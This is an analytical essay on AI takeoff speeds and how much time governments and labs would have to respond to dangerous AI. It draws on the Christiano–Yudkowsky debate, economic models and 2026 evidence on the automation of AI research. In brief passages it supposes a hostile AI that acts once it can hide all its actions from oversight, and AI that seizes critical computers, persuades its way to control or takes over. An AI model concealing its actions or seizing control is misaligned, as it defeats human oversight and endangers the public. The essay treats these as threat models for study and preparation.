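# Dangerous AI in a world already changed by weaker AI: is gradual progress safer?

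## What continuous takeoff says about the world before dangerous AI

*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from having modest effects on the world to having capabilities far beyond human ones. People have long disagreed about how gradual it will be. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a 2008 debate in which Robin Hanson expected takeoff to be gradual, like the Industrial Revolution, and Eliezer Yudkowsky expected that it might take a few hours or a few years.

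A *continuous takeoff* is AI progress without large jumps, in which every system follows slightly weaker ones. If takeoff is continuous, the first *dangerous AI* will arrive in a world that weaker AI has already changed. Dangerous AI is AI that could cause an unrecoverable catastrophe if it, or whoever controls it, tried to. For example, it might be able to seize the computers that run a great power's army, grid and banks, and hold them against every attempt to retake them. *Weaker AI* means all earlier systems, which can change the economy and do harm but could not cause such a catastrophe. The question is whether a world full of weaker AI would be better or worse able to deal with dangerous AI.

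OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has adopted the hopeful view that gradual progress is safer as company policy. Its *How we think about safety and alignment* describes the first AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can) as one point along a series of increasingly useful systems. In this view, developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one, and each release gives society time to adapt. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual-catastrophe scenarios, describes the worried view, in which AI gradually erodes key economic and political systems, people lose influence over them, and a less resilient society becomes more likely to collapse.

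According to Astral Codex Ten, a gradual takeoff has both advantages and drawbacks. People would see the revolution coming, could test AIs slightly below human level, and could bring governments on board. But the usual muddled political and economic competition would determine the outcome, and nobody would be in a position to steer it. A sudden takeoff would give no warning, but whoever had the first system would control the whole process.

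### A smooth path can be a quick one

A continuous takeoff can be fast, though many people take "continuous" to mean "slow". *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* (Barnett, 2019) uses the word to mean progress roughly in line with what one would extrapolate from the past, with no single project getting far ahead of all earlier ones. Its example is the generative adversarial network, a type of image generator. In 2014 these networks made poor black-and-white pictures of faces, and by late 2018 the faces were nearly photorealistic. Each paper in between added small improvements and more computing power to the last one.

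Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), assumes that general capabilities grow fairly smoothly with computing power, research effort and data. It assumes nothing about the rate of progress in calendar time, because improvement may accelerate. As a hypothetical example, suppose every doubling of research effort brings the same modest gain in ability, and effort doubles every two years while people do the research. If AI then takes over the work and effort doubles every two months, each gain is no bigger than before, but twelve now happen in the time one used to take.

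Raemon (2024), in *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, goes further and weakly expects the smooth path to be faster on average. If AI is useful throughout its development, it speeds up the whole process, rather than helping developers only near the end, after a late jump in usefulness.

OpenAI's page shows why it matters not to mistake smooth progress for slow progress. It treats continuity as a reason to trust learning from releasing AI systems, yet it also expects a world more different from today's than today's is from the 1500s, with the transformation starting within a few years. *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”*, by an author at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objects that being able to predict upheaval does not make a situation safer. That seems right, because continuity gives people earlier systems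 to learn from but does not guarantee enough time to learn from them.

*Diffusion*, the spread of an existing capability into use across firms, governments and households, can lag far behind what the best systems can do, so *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) distinguishes it from takeoff. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects that much of today's disagreement about risk comes from this gap, because many people who worry little expect AGI very soon but think it will take a very long time to transform the real world.

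### Christiano's argument: worse versions come first

Paul Christiano, a researcher on *alignment* (making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend), made the best-known case for expecting weaker AI to change the world before dangerous AI arrives in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. Yudkowsky went through the essay passage by passage in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021).

The argument's first premise is that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, since a worse version is easier to make. The second is that the slightly worse AI would also transform the world, with growth almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great as the better one would bring. So the incredibly intelligent AI would arrive in a world that weaker AI had already transformed.

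Christiano's argument relies largely on economic incentives. If a project can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, he reasons, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worth someone's while to raise half as much and train an AI that would merely transform the world, because they would collect six months of enormous profits. A jump would require investors to have passed up those profits. He also expects intermediate stages where others expect a jump. Before there is AI that is great at improving itself, there will be AI that is mediocre at it. Between today's AI, which is slow to deploy, and powerful AI, which will be fast to deploy, there will be AI that takes an intermediate time.

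Christiano called this "slow takeoff" and defined it as world output doubling over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. World output now takes about 25 years to double, so even slow takeoff would be much faster than growth today. His main point, which the name obscures, is that a slower takeoff means more change sooner. In a fast takeoff, weaker AI does some significant things, then AGI appears and growth jumps from 3% a year to 3,000%. A slow takeoff includes years of 30% growth in between, so somebody living shortly before superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would see much more upheaval.

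Yudkowsky finds this wording disingenuous because the two sides expect superintelligence at different dates, and people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect the large effects later by the calendar. He has a point that "sooner" has to mean sooner relative to superintelligence. But the claim still holds in that sense, which is the one that matters for anyone making preparations. In 2018, Christiano worried that people were planning for a world that looked like 2018 except that one project was about to gain a decisive advantage, when they should have been planning for a world where everything was already going crazy.

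Christiano expects weaker AI to change the world first, but this does not make him an optimist. *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) repeats his argument that by the time an AI can decisively overpower humanity with exotic technology, other AI systems will have radically advanced research and development, or else killed people in more boring ways. The same post estimates that the world will become unrecognisable within years, rather than decades, of AI having a large impact, with a real chance that it takes only months. Christiano thinks there is a good chance that the world would respond in a totally unproductive way even if people agreed about the danger, and COVID lowered his confidence further. According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), by November 2026 he thought an AI takeover was possible within six to twelve months and wanted a pause.

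### The bomb and the chimpanzee

Christiano grants one big exception from the history of technology, nuclear weapons. According to Grace's *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (2015), nobody had made an explosive twice as effective as TNT by 1940. By 1945 the best was 4,500 times as potent. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts the jump in power per kilogram at about seven thousand years of progress at the earlier rate.

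Christiano's post *the abruptness of nuclear weapons* explains why the usual pattern broke. There are discrete kinds of potential energy, with a huge gap between chemical and nuclear, and success in war depends heavily on how much energy fits into a bomb. Nobody could start with a cheap, weak version either, because with a chain reaction, making the bomb weaker or less reliable does not make it cheaper. So the first premise fails for reasons a physicist could have given in advance. The cost per unit of explosive energy, however, may not have jumped at all. AI Impacts estimates that one additional early nuclear bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, compared with $10,500 for TNT itself (both in 2014 dollars). The comparison is rough, since the TNT figure leaves out the cost of the rest of the bomb.

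Grace points out that people who compare AI with nuclear weapons often have a different jump in mind, the one at critical mass. A pile of uranium does little until it reaches that point, and then it reacts faster than anyone can intervene. Yudkowsky compares AI that improves itself to this reaction, which depends on the multiplication factor, the average number of new fissions each fission sets off. Over ten thousand generations, a reaction with a factor of 0.999 shrinks to less than a ten-thousandth of its size, while one with a factor of 1.001 grows about 22,000-fold, so a tiny difference in design can decide whether a bomb explodes. Astral Codex Ten doubts that the comparison fits, because AI has no equivalent of neutron decay, and any AI that can keep improving itself is "critical" in some sense. The open question is how fast it improves. The gap between chemical and nuclear energy also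 has no obvious counterpart in AI, so the bomb's place in the history of explosives is little evidence about whether AI will jump.

The comparison with chimpanzees is harder to dismiss. By Yudkowsky's rough estimate, chimpanzees have at least 95% of human "brain tech", but they have far less than 10% of the human effect on the planet. If AI is similar in this respect, a system slightly less capable than a dangerous one could be nearly useless, and the second premise fails.

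Christiano replies that evolution selected chimpanzees for surviving and breeding, and hardly at all for being useful in ways such as doing science or building up a culture. A trait that isn't being optimised can change abruptly when a small alteration happens to unlock it. AI developers, by contrast, optimise for usefulness at every step, so they should find the easy gains early, and usefulness should rise more evenly.

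Yudkowsky concedes that optimising for generality should change the curve somewhat, but denies that this would flatten it. He argues that chimpanzees are nearly useless because they lack general intelligence, and that the human case proves a small change in design can deliver a great deal of generality at once. Developers who want usefulness may therefore hit such a change too. He also complains that Christiano makes smoothness the default and then only rebuts the exceptions. That is a fair description of the argument, though a default with a long record behind it deserves some weight. Christiano's reply greatly weakens the chimpanzee comparison as evidence for a jump, but it does not show that AI has no such step. The second premise, that nearly the same AI has nearly the same impact, remains the weaker of the two.

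### Working with people who will know more

Shlegeris (2022), in *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work*, explains how a safety researcher's job changes if Christiano is right. In a fast takeoff, the risk of AI seizing control never looks much more obvious than it did in 2022, so the few people already worried do most of the alignment research and need to solve the technical problem themselves. In a slow takeoff, many aspects of the problem appear first in systems that don't threaten anyone's survival, and companies put many people to work on those aspects because their products misbehave.

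Today's researchers are then in what Shlegeris calls "a weird collaboration across time" with more numerous later researchers. Those researchers will have met many of the problems but may lack caution or foresight. Choosing a project today therefore depends partly on predicting what will be obvious to whom, and when. For instance, using current AI to help people evaluate the next AI once looked like an invention of alignment researchers. Shlegeris came to think that everyone would do the simple version anyway, and that the early researchers' real contribution was to work out the limits of such methods.

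Barnett similarly advises concentrating on the questions that people cannot solve as they come up. But commercial pressure may not reveal the right problems. Christiano himself expects that companies will be able to build valuable products without solving alignment, and so will not have to solve it until it is too late.

### What a response needs

The later colleagues would be working on *near-dangerous AI*, the last generations of weaker AI before the dangerous threshold. An example would be a system that could do most of the work of an AI laboratory but that the laboratory could still switch off. Whether anyone uses that stage well depends on *response capacity*, the ability of developers, governments and the public to notice a danger, agree on it and act in time. A government has some response capacity if its testers can find a dangerous ability in a model before release, its ministers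 believe them, and the law lets it block the release that week.

The *response window* is the time between the first clear signs of a danger and the arrival of systems that can cause the harm. In *An Alien Mind*, Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, writes that models are becoming superhuman at breaking into computer systems, and that there is now a "narrow window" in which to use the best available models to make critical systems more secure. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that it is worth giving up some time before takeoff to get more time during it, because time during takeoff is more valuable.

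Those who expect a world changed by weaker AI to respond better point to:

- experience with earlier failures, which helps to the extent of its *transfer*, meaning how far lessons from weaker systems hold for dangerous ones;
- help from near-dangerous AI with safety research, defence and decisions;
- rivals nearly as capable as the first dangerous system, which could help to contain it;
- *warning events* (often called warning shots), visible incidents or test results that show a danger before it can be catastrophic.

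Those who expect it to respond worse point to:

- speed, since AI that accelerates AI development can shorten the response window;
- *habituation*, a weakening reaction to a repeated stimulus, here to capable AI and its failures;
- strain on the institutions that would have to respond;
- dependence, since stopping AI costs more once diffusion has carried it into everything.

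## Does the world change before dangerous AI arrives?

Christiano's argument makes a checkable prediction, that the economy will visibly speed up before any AI is dangerous. Whether it will depends on three curves that people often draw as one:

- capability, or what the best systems can do;
- diffusion, or how far people actually use them;
- the automation of AI research, or how much of the work of building better AI is done by AI itself.

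*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers, whose median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. Their median date for the full automation of labour, which also requires the economy to adopt the machines, was 2116. Both dates now look late, and the paper warns that the wording of a question can shift such answers by ten to fifteen years. Still, the respondents seem to have expected a long delay between machines being able to do the work and the economy using them.

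AI laboratories may be able to use new models in their research with almost no delay. Suppose a new model can do most of a laboratory's research. The laboratory can start using it the day training ends, because its staff already know how to use such models and few rules prevent it. A hospital first has to negotiate a contract, test the model on its own patients and retrain its doctors. By the time the hospital has finished, the laboratory may have used the first model to build a second, and the second to build a third. If this continues for enough generations, someone will have a dangerous system while hospitals, courts and factories still work much as they did before.

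On this path, each model is only slightly better than the last, as Christiano's first premise requires. But his second premise, that the slightly worse AI would also transform the world, fails because each system becomes obsolete before it has time to spread.

### The output-doubling test

Christiano's test for slow takeoff is whether world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year. Two equally smooth growth curves can give opposite results, so the test doesn't reliably distinguish smooth progress from a jump.

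The following illustration extends a simple calculation by Christiano that adds AI output to the output of the rest of the economy. AI starts at 1% of world output, and the rest of the economy grows 3% a year. AI output triples each year in one case and grows tenfold each year in the other.

| Year | World growth if AI output triples | AI's share at year's end | World growth if AI output grows tenfold | AI's share at year's end |
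|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 3% | 12% | 9% |
| 2 | 9% | 8% | 83% | 49% |
| 3 | 19% | 20% | 440% | 90% |
| 4 | 42% | 42% | 812% | 99% |

If AI output triples each year, the first four-year doubling ends after about 4.1 years and the first one-year doubling begins about two months later, which barely counts as slow takeoff. If AI output grows tenfold each year, the first one-year doubling begins after about 1.1 years, some ten months before any four-year doubling is complete, so takeoff is fast. On these assumptions, takeoff is fast if AI output grows more than about 3.2-fold a year. AI's starting share of 1% affects only the dates.

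The more useful difference between the two cases is how much the world has already changed when the doubling year begins. AI then makes about half of world output in the tripling case and about 11% in the tenfold case. The threshold for a fast takeoff means little in itself, because takeoff would count as fast if AI output grew 3.5-fold a year, even though AI would already make almost two-fifths of world output when the doubling year began.

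People with AI tools also produce more than people and AI would separately. Christiano thinks even a modest amount of this complementarity slows takeoff significantly, because some of the growth then comes earlier. He considers the revenue of general AI systems the best early evidence. If that revenue reaches tens of trillions of dollars a year before AI transforms everything, he thinks slow takeoff is very likely.

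Christiano has nevertheless become less confident in slow takeoff. When Astral Codex Ten described the debate, he gave fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. In 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reported that Christiano had put slow takeoff at only 40% in a recent conversation. Kokotajlo himself expects takeoff to be fast by this test, because he thinks superintelligence is close and weaker systems will not have time to spread through the economy and double it. Christiano had said earlier that almost all of his probability for fast takeoff was on scenarios close to the line between fast and slow. If that is still true, his view has changed less than the new number suggests.

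### Kokotajlo's case against GDP

Kokotajlo thinks forecasters should pay much less attention to output. He cares about the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. That could be the day a misaligned system finishes training, or a period of years in which people gradually lose influence over the future.

Kokotajlo argues that AI capabilities would cause both faster growth and the point of no return, but perhaps through different capabilities and after different delays. AI has to be good at a lot of paid work, and then spread, before it can accelerate world output, but to take control it may only need to neutralise its opponents, perhaps by being very good at persuasion. Anyone who expects the two to arrive together has to explain why both the capabilities and the delays should match. Kokotajlo does not claim to know which would come first, and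 he allows that growth could accelerate years before the point of no return.

He offers the European conquests as a precedent. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the world's oceans, while world output was still roughly on its ancient trend. The Industrial Revolution is conventionally dated from 1760, and on his reading growth only really picked up around 1850. Many of the conquered peoples had therefore passed the point of no return a century or more before growth accelerated.

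The example is good evidence that world output figures can fail to reflect a catastrophe. It is weaker evidence that the catastrophe would come without visible changes, because people in the Americas in 1600 could see that their world had changed without consulting such figures. Kokotajlo would probably agree, since he wants to define slow takeoff by factors such as warnings, awareness of risk, the number of competing powers and how strange the world has become. These are harder to measure than GDP, but they bear more directly on whether anyone can respond.

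Christiano still expected growth to accelerate first. He argued that AI products will have much shorter development cycles than earlier technologies, so a firm can deploy a system and profit from it in the months or years before a substantially better one exists. That is plausible for software that a customer can start using in an afternoon, but less so for anything that needs a licence or a new factory.

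Yudkowsky goes further than Kokotajlo. In *Yudkowsky and Christiano*, he expects world output to stay on trend until the world abruptly ends. His example is vaccines. Scientists can already design one in a day and the rest of the wait is bureaucratic, so an AI that designs one in an hour changes almost nothing. He also argues that smooth progress in a skill can produce a jump in behaviour. A hostile AI that could hide 95% of what it was doing would do nothing, because it might get caught, but one that could hide everything would act.

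### Two models of the transition

Tom Davidson tried to quantify the transition in 2023, in work for the funder Open Philanthropy that he summarises in *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*. He defines takeoff as the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that firms could profitably switch within a year if they prioritised it. The starting point is already a large change, since the world pays about $50 trillion a year for labour and a fifth of that is about $10 trillion.

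Davidson's full report for Open Philanthropy divides a distance by a speed. The distance is how much more *effective compute* it takes to train the stronger AI, where effective compute is the quality of the algorithms, times the computation a dollar buys, times the dollars spent. His best guess is 10,000 times as much, though anything from ten times to a hundred million times seems plausible to him. The estimate of how long it takes then develops in steps:

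- With human investment alone, effective compute in the largest training run roughly triples each year, and takeoff lasts about 8 years.
- A more careful simulation with additional bottlenecks makes it about 12.
- Letting partly capable AI speed up research and the economy cuts it to about 5.
- Running the model many times over the range of uncertain inputs gives a median of about 3 years, with one run in ten below 0.8 years and one in ten above 12.5.

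Part of the last reduction comes from the possibility that AI research is easier to automate than the rest of the economy. If so, AI would be doing more than a fifth of AI research by the time it could do a fifth of the world's cognitive tasks.

The simulation covers only what AI could do, and Davidson estimates delays in deployment separately. If AI is aligned, he expects its actual use to take around ten years to grow from 20% of economic tasks to more than 95%. His reasons are that new technologies usually take decades to affect growth noticeably, workers will resist replacement, and people will hesitate to hand decisions to machines. He expects much less delay inside AI research, where regulation is lighter and laboratories have strong incentives to use their own systems. On his central guesses, then, AI's capabilities would be years ahead of its use in the wider economy, while its use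 in AI research would keep up with them.

He still gives only about a 15% chance that AI could disempower humanity before it adds $3 trillion a year to the economy. That sum corresponds to automating about 6% of cognitive tasks, whereas he thinks an AI able to disempower humanity could probably do more than 85% of them. Developers will also train AI for useful work and try to prevent takeovers. But he calls the 15% estimate his least robust number. It rests partly on his view that AI able to do all cognitive work was unlikely before 2030, which left years for the economy to benefit from weaker systems. Expecting such AI sooner would justify an estimate above 15%.

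Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models the economy in more detail. Investment buys computing power and better algorithms, which let AI automate more tasks. This raises output, and part of that output is reinvested in AI. An imaginary planner chooses the investment that gives people the most valuable consumption over time. In this model, investment in computing can exceed 10% of world GDP, about fifty times its 2025 level, and most of the spending comes before AI produces much. During automation, the economy grows at 2 to 20 times the usual 3% a year.

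In the model, growth speeds up well before AI can do everything. Potlogea and Ho, who work with it, report in *AI and explosive growth redux* (2025) that growth can exceed 20% a year once AI can do 30% of economically useful tasks. They had expected a stronger *Baumol effect*, in which the tasks that still need people limit growth across the economy, however cheap the other tasks become. They then added three factors that slow growth: investors who are unsure what AI will achieve, developers who capture only part of the value of their research, and displaced workers who never move to other tasks. With all three, growth was still 12% a year when 40% of tasks were automated, about as fast as East Asian economies grew at their peak.

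These results support Christiano, because they describe a world that speeds up visibly while people still do most of the work. But GATE leaves out the two things most likely to make dangerous AI arrive before the world changes. It does not model slow diffusion, and it cannot represent AI that rapidly improves its own software while the rest of the economy stays roughly the same, since very fast software progress in the model requires the whole economy to grow by more than 1,000% a year. The default settings also produce 23% growth in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely, and an optimal AI investment of $25 trillion in 2025. *GATE* (2025), the technical paper, acknowledges that a single benevolent planner is a poor stand-in for competing laboratories. The model is useful for showing how easily widespread automation would produce fast growth, but not for predicting how soon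 automation will be widespread.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will spread slowly, which will limit its impact however fast the methods improve. They looked at about fifty uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will reoffend or which children are at risk. Most still relied on simple statistical techniques that are decades old. They think safety is a major reason, because nobody can test a complex model in every situation where it will be used. One hospital tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests, then missed two-thirds of cases in practice and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

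They also warn against confusing use with reliance. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but its use accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because each round of testing on real roads had to be shown safe before a larger one could begin.

The AI Futures Project replies in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that the most aggressive adopters set the pace, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious ones. A hospital has to buy a sepsis predictor, install it and train people to use it, but a doctor can just open ChatGPT, and in one study 76% of doctors had used it for clinical decisions. Another study found that AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year, and about half of the government employees in a recent survey used it at least several times a week. Hours of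 use may also be a poor measure of influence, since people spend only a few minutes a week on Amazon despite its influence.

Doctors and lawyers who consult a chatbot still make the decisions, so these figures show wide use more than deep change. But the AI Futures Project's argument depends on adoption by AI laboratories, governments and armed forces, not on these figures. The laboratories matter most because they are lightly regulated and expert at using AI, and slow adoption in hospitals does not delay them.

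Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's role in AI research to grow gradually, and they think benefits and risks come mainly from deployment. AI Futures Project agrees that the growth will be gradual, but expects it to be extremely steep. Many harms do require a system to spread through society first. A biased sentencing tool, for example, can only hurt defendants in courts that use it. But an AI might be able to seize computers or help a small group take power even if it is used only inside a single laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence is therefore stronger on how soon AI will transform the economy than on how soon it will be dangerous. If they are right that AI will spread slowly but wrong that the risks come mainly from deployment, dangerous AI will arrive in a largely unprepared world. Yudkowsky expects something similar, and his argument also starts from regulation and institutions'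 reluctance to adopt AI.

### How changed the world is in late 2026

World output is nowhere near doubling in four years. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Jason Furman (2026), an economist who chaired the US president's Council of Economic Advisers, uses the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate the effect of data centre construction at about 0.3% of American GDP. The effect is small because the country imports most of the equipment. Adding the stock market boom that came with the construction brings the total to about 0.6%.

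Both effects come from people spending money because of AI, whereas growth in Christiano's scenario would come from work that AI does. Furman believes AI is also starting to raise productivity, but describes the signs as "debatable and not large". In an interview reported by Feng (2026) in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*, he estimated that AI may have added about half a percentage point to productivity in total since 2019. He expects annual productivity growth to rise from 1.5% to about 2.5%, rather than to the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley hope for.

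Others doubt that AI has done even this much. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* argues that the apparent boom disappears after adjusting for how intensively firms use the workers and equipment they already have. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, by Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), attributes the recent pickup mostly to factors that predate the spread of generative AI.

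Small totals can hide large changes at some firms. Furman divides firms into three groups. Most have not yet used AI on a large scale. Some are less productive for now because they are paying people to work out how to use AI and have gained little so far. Perhaps 10% have learned how to use it and have gained a lot. Carollo and colleagues similarly find that adoption is growing rapidly, although most firms use AI lightly or not at all. If the struggling firms follow the successful ones, growth could rise for years even if the models stopped improving. Investors expect more than Furman forecasts, since Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* (2026) cites a projection that the buildout will average 3.6% of American GDP a year from 2025 to 2032.

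The evidence on jobs is mixed. In a Stanford study from August 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, but they found no widespread displacement of workers. In October the Banque de France reported that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations than in others since late 2022, with no discernible drop in total headcount. Carollo and colleagues describe the effects on the American labour market as small so far. Most likely, AI has made it harder for some young people to get started in a few kinds of work but has not yet changed employment as a whole. Comparisons like these cannot easily rule out other causes, such as overhiring during the pandemic.

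AI research has changed much faster. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its agents had finished an estimated 46% of a set of research tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March. Researchers had chosen which tasks to give the agents, and the tasks would take a person two to four hours. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices.

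This does not mean that AI does 46% of OpenAI's research. Researchers choose which tasks to hand over, longer projects are harder, and the work that AI cannot do still delays the rest. Davidson roughly estimates that, because of these bottlenecks, automating 40% of the cognitive tasks in AI research would make progress about 1.8 times as fast. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests that planners who assume AGI is far off should reconsider once AI has substantially automated more than half of AI research. The success rate at OpenAI doubled in seven months, which is a reason to start measuring how much of the research AI has automated.

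AI laboratories have changed most, followed by software, some office professions, the industries that supply data centres, and the job prospects of some young people. Most firms, and output as a whole, have changed much less. This is roughly the pattern to expect if research is being automated faster than AI is spreading through the economy. If dangerous AI arrived in the next year or two, hundreds of millions of people would already be using AI, but the economy would not have been through anything like the years of 30% growth that Christiano described, and the upheaval he expected everyone to notice would have happened largely inside a few companies.

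## How much time there is to respond

If the early upheaval happens mostly inside a few companies, everyone else may see the first clear sign of danger late. Their options then depend less on how many months remain than on how many rounds of noticing, deciding and acting fit into those months. Two years is generous if a round takes three months, but barely adequate if it takes eighteen. One round is rarely enough. Suppose a government learns that a model can break into power stations, and orders developers to test for this ability before each release. Some months later, its inspectors find that models do worse in the tests than in real use, so ministers have to rewrite the order and developers have to start again.

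### An illustration with six doublings

Suppose, purely for illustration, that dangerous AI lies six doublings of capability beyond the first clear warning, and that each doubling takes four months. That leaves 24 months to respond. If AI speeds up AI research so that each doubling takes only 0.7 times as long as the one before (4 months, then 2.8, then just under 2, and so on), the six doublings take 4 × (1 − 0.7⁶) / (1 − 0.7) months, or about 11.8.

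Suppose a government needs 18 months to get from a warning to a working safeguard. Six of those months are spent on work that AI can speed up, such as analysing evidence, drafting rules and writing monitoring software. If AI makes that work four times as fast, it takes 1.5 months instead of six, and the whole response takes 13.5 months.

| Each doubling takes | Response window | 18-month response | 13.5-month response with AI help |
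|---|---|---|---|
| as long as the last | 24.0 months | 6.0 months to spare | 10.5 months to spare |
| 0.9 times as long | 18.7 months | 0.7 months to spare | 5.2 months to spare |
| 0.8 times as long | 14.8 months | 3.2 months late | 1.3 months to spare |
| 0.7 times as long | 11.8 months | 6.2 months late | 1.7 months late |

AI help changes the outcome only in the third row. In the last row, even if AI did its share of the work instantly, the rest would take twelve months, about a week longer than the window.

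Acceleration also means that exactly how capable an AI must be to cause a catastrophe makes little difference to the deadline. If danger lay twelve doublings away instead of six, the steady window would grow from 24 months to 48, but the accelerating one would grow only from 11.8 months to 13.1. (Progress could not keep accelerating this way for ever, since it would fit infinitely many doublings into 13.3 months.) Noticing late matters a great deal, because if people take four months to recognise the warning, they lose a third of the accelerating window, compared with a sixth of the steady one.

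Acceleration hurts organisations with short rounds less. A laboratory that needs three months per round gets eight rounds in the steady window and three in the accelerating one. If AI can make two of those three months' work four times faster, the laboratory gets seven rounds in the accelerating window. Acceleration therefore tends to leave the response to the laboratories, which also have the most to lose from slowing down.

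### Steps that stay at human speed

Jade Leung is chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. She told The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that she loses sleep over how fast the technology is moving relative to the governments that have to respond. Some of the delay is administrative. In September 2026 the Business and Trade Committee (2026) of the House of Commons complained to the Institute that a request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months, about half of a four-month doubling.

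AI could probably get rid of a lot of this friction, but other steps are slow for reasons unrelated to how hard the work is:

- Elections come on fixed dates. Americans who become alarmed about AI in December 2026 cannot elect a new House of Representatives until November 2028.
- Courts have to give each side time to answer, and an appeal reopens questions that seemed settled.
- Treaties need governments to trust each other's compliance and then to ratify. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took 20 months to get from its first signatures to entry into force, after years of negotiation.
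- Construction takes physical work. If a hospital has to replace vulnerable equipment, AI can choose the replacement in a minute, but somebody still has to manufacture it and install it.

British Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants a G-20 deal on AI in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). If the deal takes a year, three four-month doublings will pass before anyone starts to carry it out.

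Governments can move much faster in an emergency. In March 2020 the British Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act within a week of receiving it. But people knew what a pandemic was, other countries had already shown what an unchecked outbreak looked like, and officials could adapt existing plans and powers. Governments might have none of these advantages in an AI emergency.

Officials can shorten the response by doing slow work before the warning. In the illustration, if a legislature has already passed the law and an agency has already hired its inspectors, and this accounts for half of the twelve human-speed months, the response takes 7.5 months and fits even the 11.8-month window. IFP, an American think tank, recommends something similar in a report on "pacing" AI. It considers the link between automated research and faster AI progress poorly understood, but still thinks some preparation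 is warranted, partly because unprepared governments may react to disruption with badly reasoned measures, such as broad bans on new data centres.

### How fast AI is improving

Measurements support the four-month doubling in the illustration. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that performance in some areas was doubling every eight months. By April 2026 the Institute's figure was four months, according to techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026). One of the clearest series is for hacking, where the Institute found that the length of task models can finish alone has been doubling every few months on a narrow set of tasks, and that the doublings have been getting quicker.

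METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures something similar for software work. Its "time horizon" is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can usually complete. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, put its growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling roughly every 3.6 months, compared with threefold a year before 2024. The analysis forecast that the pace would drop back in 2026 or 2027, once developers were using a sizeable fraction of their computing power for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and could no longer increase that use so quickly.

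These series are a guide to the pace of progress, but they don't measure how close AI is to being dangerous. A model that can work alone for sixteen hours instead of eight is not twice as close to seizing a power grid. Some doublings may bring no new danger while others bring a lot, and nobody knows how many are left before AI becomes dangerous.

The best evidence on how much AI is speeding up its own development comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR's staff spent eleven weeks inside the company. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast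 as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 times or 3 times would not surprise them. They guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that they were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and that they found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

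The estimated speed-up depends a good deal on the method. The main measure, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, gives 1.9 times the earlier rate, but other reasonable analyses give from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, stresses that Anthropic redacted the most useful evidence. METR reports this too, and adds that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Although its size is much less certain, the speed-up is probably real, because nearly all the estimates show an increase and a team with unusual access found the private evidence more persuasive than the public evidence.

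Doubling the pace of progress takes more than doubling the pace of research work. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, points out that AI assistance does not by itself give Anthropic more chips or data, and that researchers use up the easiest ideas first, so the research work must have sped up by far more than a factor of two. The steps that AI cannot shorten slow laboratories down, as they do the government in the illustration, though the laboratories' slow steps are shorter than an election cycle.

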